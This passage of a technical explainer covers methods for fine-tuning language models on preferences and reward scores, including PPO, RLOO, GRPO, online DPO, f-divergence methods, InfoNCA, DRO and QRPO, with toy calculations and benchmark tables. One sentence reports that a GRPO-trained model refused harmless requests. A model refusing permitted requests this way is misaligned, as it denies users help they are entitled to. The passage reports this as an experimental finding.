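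*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) describes training a model with 117 million parameters to write positive text. Minimising reverse KL gave the highest sentiment scores and the least varied text. It brought the policy closest to the target as measured by reverse KL, but did not bring it closer by the other three measures. In a repeat of the experiment with a target that the network could represent exactly, variety dropped early in training and then recovered. The loss of variety was therefore due partly to the network's limits and partly to the stage of training.

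### PPO, RLOO and GRPO

Practical algorithms differ mainly in how they choose the baseline and how often they reuse a batch of responses.

PPO treats every token as a separate action. It estimates advantages with a value network, a second trained model that predicts from a partial response how much reward the finished one will earn. The reward model gives a score only at the end, so the value network spreads credit over the earlier tokens. A setting named λ controls how much the advantage estimates rely on these predictions. At λ = 1, advantages use the reward the response actually earned. Lower values rely more on the predictions, which makes the estimates less noisy but biased.

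PPO also takes several updates on one batch, although the policy has changed after the first. It corrects for this with the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, and limits the ratio's influence by clipping:

maximise: min( ratio · advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · advantage )

Suppose C is a single token with an old probability of 0.2, and ε is 0.2. C has a positive advantage, so raising its probability improves the objective up to 0.24. After that, the objective is flat. A has a negative advantage, so lowering its probability from 0.5 improves the objective only down to 0.4.

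**RLOO** (REINFORCE leave-one-out) does not use a value network. The policy generates k responses to the same prompt, and the baseline for each response is the average R of the other k − 1. Lambert explains that leaving out a response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that response, so the gradient estimate is unbiased.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that language models rarely need PPO's safeguards, which were meant for policies that start out random, where one bad update can be ruinous. A fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens. In their PPO runs, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch, and removing it did no harm. Reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as they lowered λ to rely more on the value network.

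With GPT-4 as the judge, the RLOO models beat the original summaries 77.9% of the time, against 67.6% for PPO. On a dialogue dataset with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rates were 64.1% for RLOO and 32.0% for PPO. But that PPO model's responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, while RLOO's averaged about 60, which suggests that the PPO run had gone wrong. The result is therefore stronger evidence that RLOO is easy to get working than it is that PPO is inherently worse. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) later applied RLOO to chains of thought, and *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) extended it to tasks with many steps.

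**GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, also samples a group of responses per prompt. It subtracts the mean reward of the whole group from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. It keeps PPO's ratios and clipping, and usually puts the KL penalty in a separate term of the loss.

Suppose the policy writes A, A, B and C.

| Response | Reward | RLOO advantage | Reward minus group mean | GRPO advantage |
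|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.00 | −0.75 | −0.90 |
| A | 0 | −1.00 | −0.75 | −0.90 |
| B | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| C | 2 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1.51 |

Within any group, the three columns differ only by a constant factor. RLOO's values are always k/(k − 1) times those from mean subtraction, so switching between the two is equivalent to changing the step size. GRPO's factor depends on how spread out the rewards are, and this changes where training ends. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large groups and no clipping, each round of GRPO leads to the reference policy multiplied by exp(advantage/β) and normalised, where the advantage is the reward standardised under the previous policy.

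In the toy example, these rounds settle at 0.06, 0.19 and 0.75 instead of the target's 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 would give the same values, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, even though the KL-regularised target for those rewards was barely different from the reference. A developer who uses GRPO in this form can query scores but discards their overall scale for each prompt. Lanchantin and colleagues subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which keeps the original target.

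Training for mathematical reasoning often departs further from the shared objective. Lambert reports that many developers remove the KL penalty for this kind of training. Without it, any policy that writes only the highest-scoring responses is optimal, and the reference policy matters only as a starting point.

### DPO and IPO on fresh pairs

A developer can train on the model's own responses without using a policy gradient. Guo and colleagues turned DPO, IPO and SLiC into online methods without changing their loss functions. At each step, the policy writes two responses to a prompt, a larger language model picks the better one, and the usual loss updates the policy on that pair. The policies were an extra-small version of Google's PaLM 2, and the labeller was a large version. To stop the labeller from favouring whichever response came first, they showed it each pair in both orders and averaged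 its scores. Human raters preferred the online versions about 66% of the time, but the source of the labels also differed, because the offline versions had learned from labels made by people.

In online DPO, the policy's parameters affect both which responses the policy samples and the loss on those responses. In offline DPO they affect only the loss, and in reinforcement learning they affect only the sampling. Guo and colleagues ignore the effect on sampling when they compute the gradient, and treat the sampled pair and its label as fixed. Each update is therefore an ordinary DPO step on a dataset of responses that the current policy has just generated.

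On the first step, the policy still equals the reference, so DPO gives every pair the same weight. If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the expected update is proportional to a policy gradient that uses IPO's reward, the chance of beating a response from the reference policy. Subtracting the mean of 0.5 from the chances of 0.35, 0.57 and 0.76 leaves −0.15, 0.07 and 0.26, each about a fifth of the corresponding advantage (−0.7, 0.3 and 1.3).

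DPO and IPO differ later in training. If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO has the same optimum whichever pairs it trains on, as long as the pairs connect all the responses, directly or indirectly. Fresh pairs therefore change how quickly and evenly the policy approaches that optimum. IPO's optimum depends on the competing responses, so when these come from the current policy, the optimum changes as the policy changes.

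Fresh pairs do not solve the problem of unanimous labels. When Lanchantin and colleagues train DPO with a reward model, they label the highest-scoring response the winner and the lowest-scoring the loser. C would then beat B every time, even though their rewards differ by only 1. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) calls binary labels a bottleneck for this kind of training and has the AI annotator supply scores instead.

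### What it costs to score new responses

Offline DPO trains on stored text, so a developer can compute the reference model's probabilities once, before training begins. Online methods have to generate responses token by token and then wait for their scores. To train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Lanchantin and colleagues used 8 NVIDIA H200 processors for generation and 32 for training.

| Method | New responses per prompt | Models needed during training | What each score is compared with |
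|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | None | Policy, reference | No scores |
| Online DPO | At least 2 | Policy, reference, labeller | The other response in the pair |
| PPO | 1 | Policy, reference, reward model, value network | The value network's prediction |
| RLOO | At least 2 | Policy, reference, reward model | The average of the other responses |
| GRPO | A group, often 8 or more | Policy, reference, reward model | The group's mean and spread |

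A verifier can replace the reward model, which saves memory when the verifier is a simple program. The model that writes the responses can also be refreshed less often, so that many responses can be produced in parallel. In one set of DPO runs, Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed it only every 100 updates and reached 58.9% accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems, against 58.7% when they refreshed it at every update. Training at that interval was unstable for open-ended instructions, where they used intervals of 5 and 10 updates instead.

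Sampling also makes gradients noisier. In the toy example, 41% of groups of four contain no C, so the best response gets no direct credit in those updates. A group provides no signal when all its responses get the same reward, which is common in maths when a problem is too easy or too hard. DPO has no pair to train on then either, and Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such problems, about half of the maths problems in each batch. Their online DPO runs sometimes diverged suddenly, and on maths tasks the policy's output became much less varied during training with both DPO and GRPO.

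### Other distances to the same target

The policy gradient minimises reverse KL, but a developer with query access can choose another measure of distance. The f-divergences are a family of such measures, each defined by a convex function f, and the family includes both directions of KL. For all of them, Go and colleagues derive a gradient of the same form:

∇D = average over y sampled from π of f′( π(y|x) / target(y|x) ) · ∇log π(y|x)

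This is a policy gradient with −f′ in place of the reward. f-DPG therefore trains on the policy's own samples even when the divergence is forward KL, which seems to call for samples from the target. The other divergences, unlike reverse KL, require an estimate of Z(x), which can be obtained by averaging π_ref · exp(r/β) / π over the policy's samples. At the start of the toy example, that quantity is 1, 2.72 and 7.39 for A, B and C, and its average under the policy is 2.79, the true value of Z.

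The table gives the advantages for the first update under four divergences.

| Divergence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | −0.70 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| Forward KL | −0.64 | −0.03 | 1.65 |
| Total variation | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| Jensen-Shannon | −0.31 | 0.06 | 0.68 |

Forward KL slightly lowers B's probability because the policy's 0.30 is above the target's 0.29. The two measures differ more when the policy's probability is far from the target's. If the target makes a response 1,000 times as likely as the policy does, its reward is 1,000 under forward KL and 6.9 under reverse KL. If the policy makes a response 1,000 times as likely as the target does, its reward is close to 0 under forward KL and −6.9 under reverse KL.

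Rare but very large rewards make training noisy. Go and colleagues trained models to include a particular word, such as "amazing", which appeared in about one in 1,000 of the original model's texts. Minimising forward KL performed worst of the methods they compared, even when measured by forward KL. Jensen-Shannon divergence, which doesn't produce such extreme rewards, gave a good balance between meeting the goal and keeping the text varied. On the sentiment task, the differences between methods persisted in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

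The f-GRPO method of Haldar and colleagues has a similar name but uses f-divergences differently. It splits the policy's responses into those that score above average and those that score below, and increases the divergence between the two groups. In their theory, with suitable choices of f, each round removes all below-average responses, and the policy ends up writing only the highest-scoring ones. In the toy example, it would always write C, even with a KL penalty. This goal differs from the shared objective and makes sense mainly when the scores are trustworthy.

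On maths problems with a verifier, f-GRPO did slightly better than GRPO for models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In one set of runs, accuracy on 500 maths problems rose from 60.6% to between 61.2% and 61.9%, depending on the divergence, but results on harder competition problems were mixed. With a learned reward model for safety, the model trained with GRPO refused harmless requests, and adding a loss on fixed preference pairs reduced these refusals.

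### Imitating the best of n

A simpler way to use scores is to have the model generate n responses and return the one with the highest score. This best-of-n selection requires no training, but the model must generate n responses for every prompt. Best-of-n distillation trains a policy to reproduce the selected responses in a single attempt, which moves the extra computation into training.

The best of four samples from the reference policy is C if at least one of them is C, which has probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 0.59. The probabilities for A and B are 0.06 and 0.35. This distribution has an average reward of 1.53 and a KL divergence of 0.56, for an objective of 0.97, not far below the maximum of 1.03. But best-of-four uses only the order of the rewards, so it would choose the same responses if the rewards were 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

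RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) applies this idea repeatedly, fine-tuning the policy on the best of k responses and then sampling again from the updated policy. With perfect imitation and no KL penalty, the second round of best-of-four would give C a probability of 0.97, well above the target. Developers can include the KL penalty in the ranking score, but Ahmadian and colleagues found that RAFT handled strong penalties poorly.

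RAFT also discards most of the responses that the reward model has scored. In Ahmadian and colleagues' runs, RLOO with two samples per prompt roughly matched or exceeded the reward of RAFT with four. Adding random noise to the rewards hurt RAFT more than RLOO, because a single scoring error can make RAFT train on the wrong response, whereas RLOO learns from every score in the group.

### Transforming and combining rewards

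Numerical scores can also be reshaped before training. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, object that a Bradley-Terry reward keeps growing with improvements that hardly matter. Suppose one response beats an acceptable answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, the raw rewards multiply the probability ratio of the second response to the first by about ten, compared with the reference model. A person would see little difference between the two responses, and a learned reward model probably can't tell them apart reliably.

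They define a good response as one that would beat a chosen comparison response, and use the log probability of being good as the new reward:

u(x, y) = log σ( r(x, y) − r(x, comparison) )

The factor of ten falls to 1.01. In the toy example, with B as the comparison response, the gap from A to B shrinks from 1 to 0.62 and the gap from B to C shrinks to 0.38. The target becomes 0.31, 0.35 and 0.34, which favours moving away from A over reaching C. Subtracting the comparison reward without taking log σ would leave the target unchanged, because it is a constant shift.

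The new rewards are also easier to combine. If judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response, adding the two transformed rewards gives the log probability that it is good in both respects. A response with a 90% chance of being good on each count has the same total raw reward as one with chances of 45% and 99%. But the first has a higher total transformed reward, because it is about 1.8 times as likely to be good in both respects (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, versus 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45).

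Wang and colleagues tested this with PPO on a small PaLM 2 model. For helpfulness, they scored 64 responses to each training prompt and used the estimated 85th percentile as the comparison reward. The transformed reward produced higher win rates than the raw one at every distance from the starting model, according to two evaluators. It also made the model less likely to format answers as lists or tell people to consult a professional, both of which the raw reward had encouraged.

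Query access made the comparison reward easy to set, but the transformation works on any scored response, including one from a fixed dataset. It can't be applied to two sets of hard labels. If one judge prefers the first response in a pair for helpfulness and another prefers the second for harmlessness, there is no way to tell from the labels how to weigh one preference against the other.

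## The view that reward scores matter more than new responses

The reward transformation that Wang and colleagues proposed needs a score for each response, but the responses can come from a fixed dataset. Much of the other benefit of a reward model may also be available without new responses. On this view, offline DPO falls short mainly because a hard label omits how much better one response is than the other, which affects the target distribution. A developer can add this information by scoring the stored responses once with a reward model, and can then train without generating any text.

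Scoring existing responses takes much less compute than online training. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that a developer can score all the responses in parallel before training starts, and that scoring a finished response is much faster than generating a new one token by token. The reward model can also be far larger than the policy, because nobody has to run it once the scores exist.

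Scores can also be easier to collect than comparisons. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, point out that comparing four responses pairwise takes six judgments, while scoring them takes four. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, note that users can rate single responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at a much larger scale than paid raters can compare pairs.

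### Why a single score is not enough

The target distribution gives the correct log ratio for every response:

β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y) − β log Z(x)

The obvious way to train on scores is therefore regression, adjusting the policy until the two sides are equal for each stored response. The obstacle is Z(x). Without the last term, the target probabilities for A, B and C in the toy example would be 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which add up to 2.79 instead of 1.

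Z(x) determines whether a response should become more or less likely. B's probability should fall slightly even though its reward is above the reference policy's average of 0.70, because C has a higher reward and the probabilities must sum to one. Z(x) also differs from prompt to prompt, so a developer can't tune it as a single constant.

Subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another removes Z(x), just as it did in the derivation of DPO:

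β · m = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Here m is the margin, with y₁ in place of the winner and y₂ in place of the loser. A loss on differences between responses doesn't require Z(x), but a loss on a single response requires learning it, estimating it or using a reward for which it is known.

### Matching gaps between rewards

Fisch and colleagues turn the last equation into a squared error:

distillation loss = average of [ r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β · m ]²

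Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. Here, the policy is trained so that the difference in its implicit reward between two responses matches the difference in their explicit rewards. Swapping y₁ and y₂ changes the sign of the expression inside the brackets but does not change its square, so the pairs need no preference labels. IPO is the special case in which the preferred response always has a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0.

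The reward gap between A and B is 1, so the loss is smallest at a margin of 1. At that margin, B is 1.63 times as likely as A, which matches the target. Training on a hard label would continue to increase those odds.

Fisch and colleagues prove that a policy that minimises this loss also maximises the KL-regularised objective, for any positive β. Their proof does not assume the Bradley-Terry model, but it requires finite rewards and data that include every possible pair of responses to every prompt.

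Developers rarely know the true reward, but they can train a reward model on their preference pairs and use it to score those same pairs. Although this adds no new preference data, it restores the protection against overfitting that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues said DPO loses, because a regularised reward model gives finite scores even when the labels are unanimous.

Fisch and colleagues show how badly DPO can fail without that protection. They analyse a case where no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Minimising the DPO loss then requires the probabilities of the rejected responses to go to zero, but those of the preferred responses only have to stay above zero, so almost all of the probability can end up on text outside the dataset. They also study a policy that ignores word order, and show that DPO can move probability from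 the preferred response to sequences that just repeat the words that best distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one.

Distillation removes the infinite target but, like DPO, constrains only the difference between two responses. In experiments with small PaLM 2 models, Fisch and colleagues found that distillation performed about as well as earlier direct methods on unbiased preference data. It performed better on biased data, particularly in a variant that hedges against errors in the reward model.

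### Reward-aware preference optimisation

Another way to compare gaps is to convert them into win probabilities. NVIDIA used this approach, called reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), to train Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct in 2024, and Sun and colleagues later extended it to a family of losses that also includes the squared error. The version with probabilities is a KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions, which are distributions with only two outcomes:

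RPO loss = p\* log(p\*/p) + (1 − p\*) log((1 − p\*)/(1 − p))

where p\* = σ(η · (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))) and p = σ(β · m)

The explicit rewards, scaled by η, determine p\*, and the policy determines p. The loss is zero when p equals p\*, which happens when β · m equals η times the reward gap. For A and B with η = 1, p\* is 0.73.

| Margin | Odds of B over A | DPO, hard label | RPO, Bernoulli KL | Squared error |
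|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.63 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 89 | 0.007 | 0.77 | 16 |
| 10 | 13,000 | 0.00005 | 2.11 | 81 |

The objective reduces to DPO when the reward gap is infinite, because p\* is then 1, the second term disappears, and the first becomes −log σ(β · m). Conservative DPO (cDPO) sets p\* to a constant below 1. Setting it to 0.9, for example, assumes a reward gap of log 9, or about 2.2, for every pair.

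The Bernoulli and squared losses have the same optimum on A and B, but extreme scores affect the squared loss much more. At the start of training, a pair with a reward gap of 20 gives a gradient with respect to β · m of magnitude 0.5 under the Bernoulli loss and 40 under the squared loss. A few badly scored responses can therefore dominate training with the squared loss. When Sun and colleagues trained 8- and 70-billion-parameter models on fixed pairs, the Bernoulli loss did about as well as DPO and the squared loss did worse, so knowing the reward gaps brought no clear benefit in that experiment.

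### From regression to reinforcement learning

The squared error extends to any number K of responses to the same prompt. Let a_k be β times the log ratio of response k, and r_k its reward. From each a_k, subtract the average of the other K − 1, and call the result â_k. Do the same with the rewards to get r̂_k. The loss is then:

leave-one-out loss = ½ · sum over k of ( â_k − r̂_k )²

Z(x) would shift every a_k by the same amount, so the subtraction cancels it. Differentiating gives the direction of the update:

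β · K/(K − 1) · sum over k of ( r̂_k − â_k ) · ∇ log π(y_k|x)

The factor r̂_k − â_k is the RLOO advantage. Sun and colleagues conclude that RLOO is this squared error applied to responses sampled from the current policy.

There is good theoretical support for the value of scores. RLOO is derived from an average over the policy's own responses, but a developer can compute the same loss on stored ones. If the policy can fit every reward gap exactly, the source of the responses doesn't change the optimum, as long as they cover everything the policy could write. A real network can't fit every gap exactly, and training on stored responses favours accuracy on text it may never produce.

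### A softmax over scored responses

Chen and colleagues use a guessing game to derive a loss for several responses. Someone draws one response from the target distribution and K − 1 from the reference policy, shuffles them, and shows you only their rewards. You then guess which one came from the target. The probability that it was response i is proportional to target(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x), which equals exp(r_i/β)/Z(x). Z(x) is the same for every response, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised.

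Their method, InfoNCA, trains the policy to give the same answer to this game as the rewards do:

InfoNCA loss = −sum over i of s_i · log p_i

where s_i = exp(r_i/α) / sum over j of exp(r_j/α), and p_i = exp(a_i) / sum over j of exp(a_j)

The s_i are soft labels computed from the scores, with a temperature α that controls how sharply they favour the best response. With one each of A, B and C and α = 1, the labels are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The policy's predictions start at one third each, so training begins by lowering the predictions for A and B and raising the one for C. It stops when the log ratios differ by as much as the rewards do, as they do at the target.

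As α approaches zero, the soft labels become 0, 0 and 1. With two responses, the result is the DPO loss. Sun and colleagues' extension of the Bernoulli loss to several responses is also InfoNCA, apart from a term that does not depend on the policy.

Chen and colleagues tested InfoNCA on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. A common way to prepare these data for DPO is to keep the best response and a random one of the other three, which discards two responses and the scores. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with each method. MT-bench grades answers out of 10, AlpacaEval reports a win rate, and the last column gives the share of direct comparisons won against ordinary DPO.

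| Method | MT-bench | AlpacaEval | Wins against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best response and one other | 7.34 | 90.60% | 50.0% |
| DPO, best response paired with each of the other three | 7.22 | 91.60% | 58.1% |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29% | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA, all four scored responses | 7.63 | 92.35% | 56.9% |

InfoNCA beat ordinary DPO on all three measures, but DPO with the best response paired against all the others won slightly more direct comparisons without using the size of the gaps between scores. When Chen and colleagues gave InfoNCA only two scored responses per prompt, it reached about 7.4 on MT-bench and 90.7% on AlpacaEval, almost the same as DPO. Most of the improvement seems to come from having more responses per prompt, although using the scores was a better way to learn from those responses than adding up DPO losses. GPT-4 supplied both the training scores and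 the benchmark grades, which probably favours any method that follows the scores closely.

### The same loss with and without scores

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *f-PO*, separate the choice of label from the choice of loss. For a pair, their loss is:

f-PO loss = w · f(p/w) + (1 − w) · f((1 − p)/(1 − w))

Here p is σ(β · m), as in RPO, and f is the convex function that defines an f-divergence. If rewards are available, w is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). If only a hard label is available, w is 1 − ε for some small ε, and the weights w and 1 − w become 1 and 0 as ε goes to zero. With f(u) = −log u, the loss with rewards is RPO's Bernoulli loss, and the loss with weights 1 and 0 is the DPO loss.

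An f-divergence is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the best p is w for any suitable f. The choice of f changes how training gets there and what it sacrifices if it can't, but the label sets the destination. With β = 1, these are the destinations for A and B:

| Label | w | Best margin | Odds of B over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores with a gap of 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 1.63 |
| Smoothed hard label, ε = 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 5.4 |
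| Smoothed hard label, ε = 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.6 | 59 |
| Hard label | 1 | None | Unlimited |

Smoothing a hard label keeps the odds from growing without limit by assigning every pair the same arbitrary reward gap. Reward scores let the target odds vary from pair to pair.

Han and colleagues recommend a divergence from the α family, which ranges between forward and reverse KL. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with it reached a win rate of up to 45.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a newer version of the benchmark that can adjust for answer length.

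### Learning a substitute for Z(x)

A log of user ratings often has just one scored response per prompt, which leaves nothing to subtract. Richemond and colleagues therefore train a second network, V(x), alongside the policy to take the place of β log Z(x). They call the method direct reward optimisation, or DRO:

DRO loss = ½ · average of [ r(x, y) − V(x) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) ]²

V(x) has to equal β log Z(x) because the policy's probabilities must add up to 1, even though nothing in the loss directly sets it to that value. The loss is zero only if π(y|x) equals π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − V(x))/β) for every response in the data. In the toy example, the three probabilities must be 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, each multiplied by exp(−V). They add up to 1 only if V is log 2.79, or 1.03.

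The argument fails if the data omit responses that the reference policy can generate. If the data contain only A and B, any V of at least 0.27 gives zero loss, and C gets the remaining probability. That probability is zero at V = 0.27 and the correct 0.53 at V = 1.03. Richemond and colleagues' proof that the optimum is unique therefore assumes that the stored responses cover the same set as the reference policy.

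With stored responses, the choice of V(x) changes the average update, even though V(x) resembles the baseline in a policy gradient. An error in V(x) can even reverse the direction of an update. For example, if the data contain only B, with its reward of 1, training makes B more likely when V(x) is 0 and slightly less likely when V(x) is 1.03.

Richemond and colleagues bound the damage. If the stored responses come from a distribution μ, and π is the best policy for a given V, then π's log probabilities differ from the target's by at most:

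(2/β) · largest value over y of | (error in V) · (1 − π(y|x)/μ(y|x)) |

The second factor is zero when the policy and the data have the same distribution, so a poor V does no harm if the responses are the policy's own. This supports the case for fresh responses, because a developer needs to know less about Z(x) when the data match the policy.

On UltraFeedback, with T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters, DRO clearly beat KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), another method for single responses. Richemond and colleagues criticise KTO for assuming the same Z for every prompt in a batch. DRO avoids this assumption, but it is less simple than DPO because it has to train two networks together.

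### Choosing a reward for which Z is known

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, compute Z exactly by changing the reward. They start by observing that the sum over all responses is an average over the reference policy:

Z(x) = average of exp(r(x, y)/β), over responses y sampled from π_ref

Z(x) is the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over responses y drawn from the reference policy. Two responses with the same reward contribute equally to this average, so Z(x) depends only on how rewards are distributed under that policy. In statistics, Z(x) is the moment generating function of the reward, evaluated at 1/β.

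Estimating the partition function from a few scored samples is infeasible in typical settings because it is an average of exp(reward/β). If rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and β is 0.1, the average depends mainly on responses about 10 standard deviations better than the mean, which almost never occur. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take around 10^40 samples per prompt.

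They replace the reward with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher:

q(x, y) = probability that r(x, y′) ≤ r(x, y), for y′ sampled from π_ref

If rewards vary continuously, a reference response has a 10% chance of being in the bottom 10%, a 50% chance of being in the bottom half, and so on. Its quantile is therefore uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt, reference policy or reward model. The average becomes an integral that anyone can solve:

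Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β · (exp(1/β) − 1)

A developer can then train on single responses with a regression that has no unknown terms:

QRPO loss = average of [ q(x, y) − β log Z − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) ]²

At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,200 and β log Z is 0.77. Training therefore raises a response's probability only if that response beats more than 77% of the reference policy's responses. The best responses become 10 times as likely, while a response of median quality falls to 7% of its former probability. At β = 0.01, the threshold is about 95%.

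The formula does not apply to rewards with only a few possible values, such as whether a program passes a test. In the toy example, the quantiles of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.8 and 1. With β = 1, the true Z is 2.04, but the formula gives 1.72, so the target probabilities would add up to 1.18. Matrenok and colleagues give a separate version for such cases, which estimates the average directly.

QRPO also has a different target from the original KL-regularised objective. With the correct Z, the target probabilities in the toy example are 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, compared with 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 for the original rewards. Quantiles depend only on the order of the rewards, so QRPO ignores the size of the gaps between them, as best-of-n selection does. Matrenok and colleagues describe its optimum as close to a best-of-n policy with n = 1/β + 1, or 11 at β = 0.1. A developer can reshape the reward by applying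 a function g to the quantile, which makes Z the integral of exp(g(t)/β). Setting g to the logarithm gives best-of-n exactly, but it did slightly worse in their early tests.

To estimate the quantiles, the developer has to generate and score reference responses before training. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 per prompt. The number matters most when the training responses also come from the reference policy, because more references then help to tell the training responses apart. When a stronger model wrote the training responses, one to three references were enough, because those responses scored higher than almost all the references. The references can also be used as training data.

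### How QRPO compares with DPO

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models per method and used ArmoRM as the reward model in all the chat experiments. DPO used only ArmoRM's choice of the better response in each pair. REBEL, another 2024 method, used the squared error described above to match the gaps between ArmoRM's scores. The chat rows in the table give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last row gives the average share of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems.

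| Model and data | DPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 30.2% | 26.1% | 32.7% |

QRPO did better than DPO with Llama, but the Mistral results are mixed. With Mistral, DPO had the higher win rate on both datasets before adjusting for length (49.8% against 46.6%, and 39.0% against 36.7%). The LeetCode difference is 2.5 points, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.4 across runs.

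REBEL's results are harder to reconcile with the idea that reward gaps are what DPO lacks. Although REBEL used reward gaps and DPO did not, it never clearly beat DPO and sometimes did much worse. Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern with squared error on fixed pairs. The squared loss may partly explain this, since Sun and colleagues' Bernoulli version did about as well as DPO.

QRPO's advantage also can't come from precise magnitudes. On Magpie-Air, the runs in the table used a single reference response per prompt, so each estimated quantile was either 0 or 1. This binary label compares the training response with one the model would have written, a comparison that a stored pair doesn't include. The better explanation for QRPO's gains is therefore that it has a fixed target for each response, which determines whether training raises or lowers that response's probability.

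Chen and colleagues provide independent evidence for this. They also proposed NCA, which classifies a single response as coming from the target or the reference, and so trains on that response's absolute log ratio. On UltraInteract, a set of reasoning problems with preference pairs but no scores, NCA raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 24.5% to 35.7%, while DPO raised it to only 25.5%. With a larger model that started at 56.3%, NCA raised the average to 57.9% and DPO lowered it to 50.1%. During training, the winning responses became more likely under NCA and less likely under DPO.

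ArmoRM's developers trained it not to favour long answers, and training on its scores preserved this property, while training on preference labels lost it. In the Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, QRPO and REBEL showed no clear relation between an answer's length and its implicit reward, whereas longer answers had higher implicit rewards under DPO. SimPO, which trains on pairs but divides each response's log probability by its length, produced shorter answers than DPO but showed the same bias. It came close to QRPO on most of the chat tests but scored only 22.3% on LeetCode.

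### Responses without a score

These losses all constrain the policy on responses in the dataset, but they differ in what they imply for other responses. In the earlier example, a good reference policy writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and the dataset contains only A and B. Matching the reward gap between A and B does not determine C's probability, and neither does a hard label.

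Knowing Z(x) changes this. For this policy log Z is 1.84, so the log ratios of A and B should be −1.84 and −0.84. Their probabilities should therefore fall to 0.02 and 0.04, even though B is the better of the two. The remaining 0.94 correctly goes to C. The dataset contains no score for C, but C's reward affects the result through Z(x) because the reference policy generates C most of the time.

This works because C is the only response left. A language model has an enormous number of unscored responses, and Z(x) fixes only their combined probability. How training divides that probability among them depends on how the network generalises from the text it has seen. Scores on stored responses cannot correct a bad division, and one would not change the losses above.

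The theorems reflect this in what they require of the data:

| Method | Scored responses per prompt | Treatment of Z(x) | Condition on the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation and RPO on pairs | 2 | Cancels | Pairs cover everything the policy could write |
| InfoNCA | 2 or more | Cancels | Responses come from the reference policy |
| DRO | 1 | Learned by a second network | Data cover the same responses as the reference policy |
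| QRPO | 1, plus 1 to 20 reference samples | Known exactly | Rewards vary continuously under the reference policy |

No finite dataset covers everything a language model could write. UltraFeedback does not meet InfoNCA's condition either, because a range of other models wrote its responses. QRPO has the mildest condition, but its reference samples can miss good responses that the starting model rarely writes. In the original toy example, three samples miss C 51% of the time. The quantiles also become less useful as the policy improves, since nearly all of its responses eventually beat nearly all of the reference's. Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference policy and sampling again, which requires some of the generation that offline training was meant to avoid.

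## Do new responses explain the gap between online and offline training?

If the data compare only A with B, the DPO and IPO losses do not constrain the probability of C, as the earlier examples showed. If C is a bad response, a policy can produce it 90% of the time and still fit the labels perfectly. A developer who sampled from that policy would notice the problem almost immediately.

Theory therefore gives good reason to expect online training to do better when the data are narrow. But the most detailed experiment on whether narrow data cause the gap that researchers measure, from 2024, suggests that they are only part of the cause.

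### What the data have to cover

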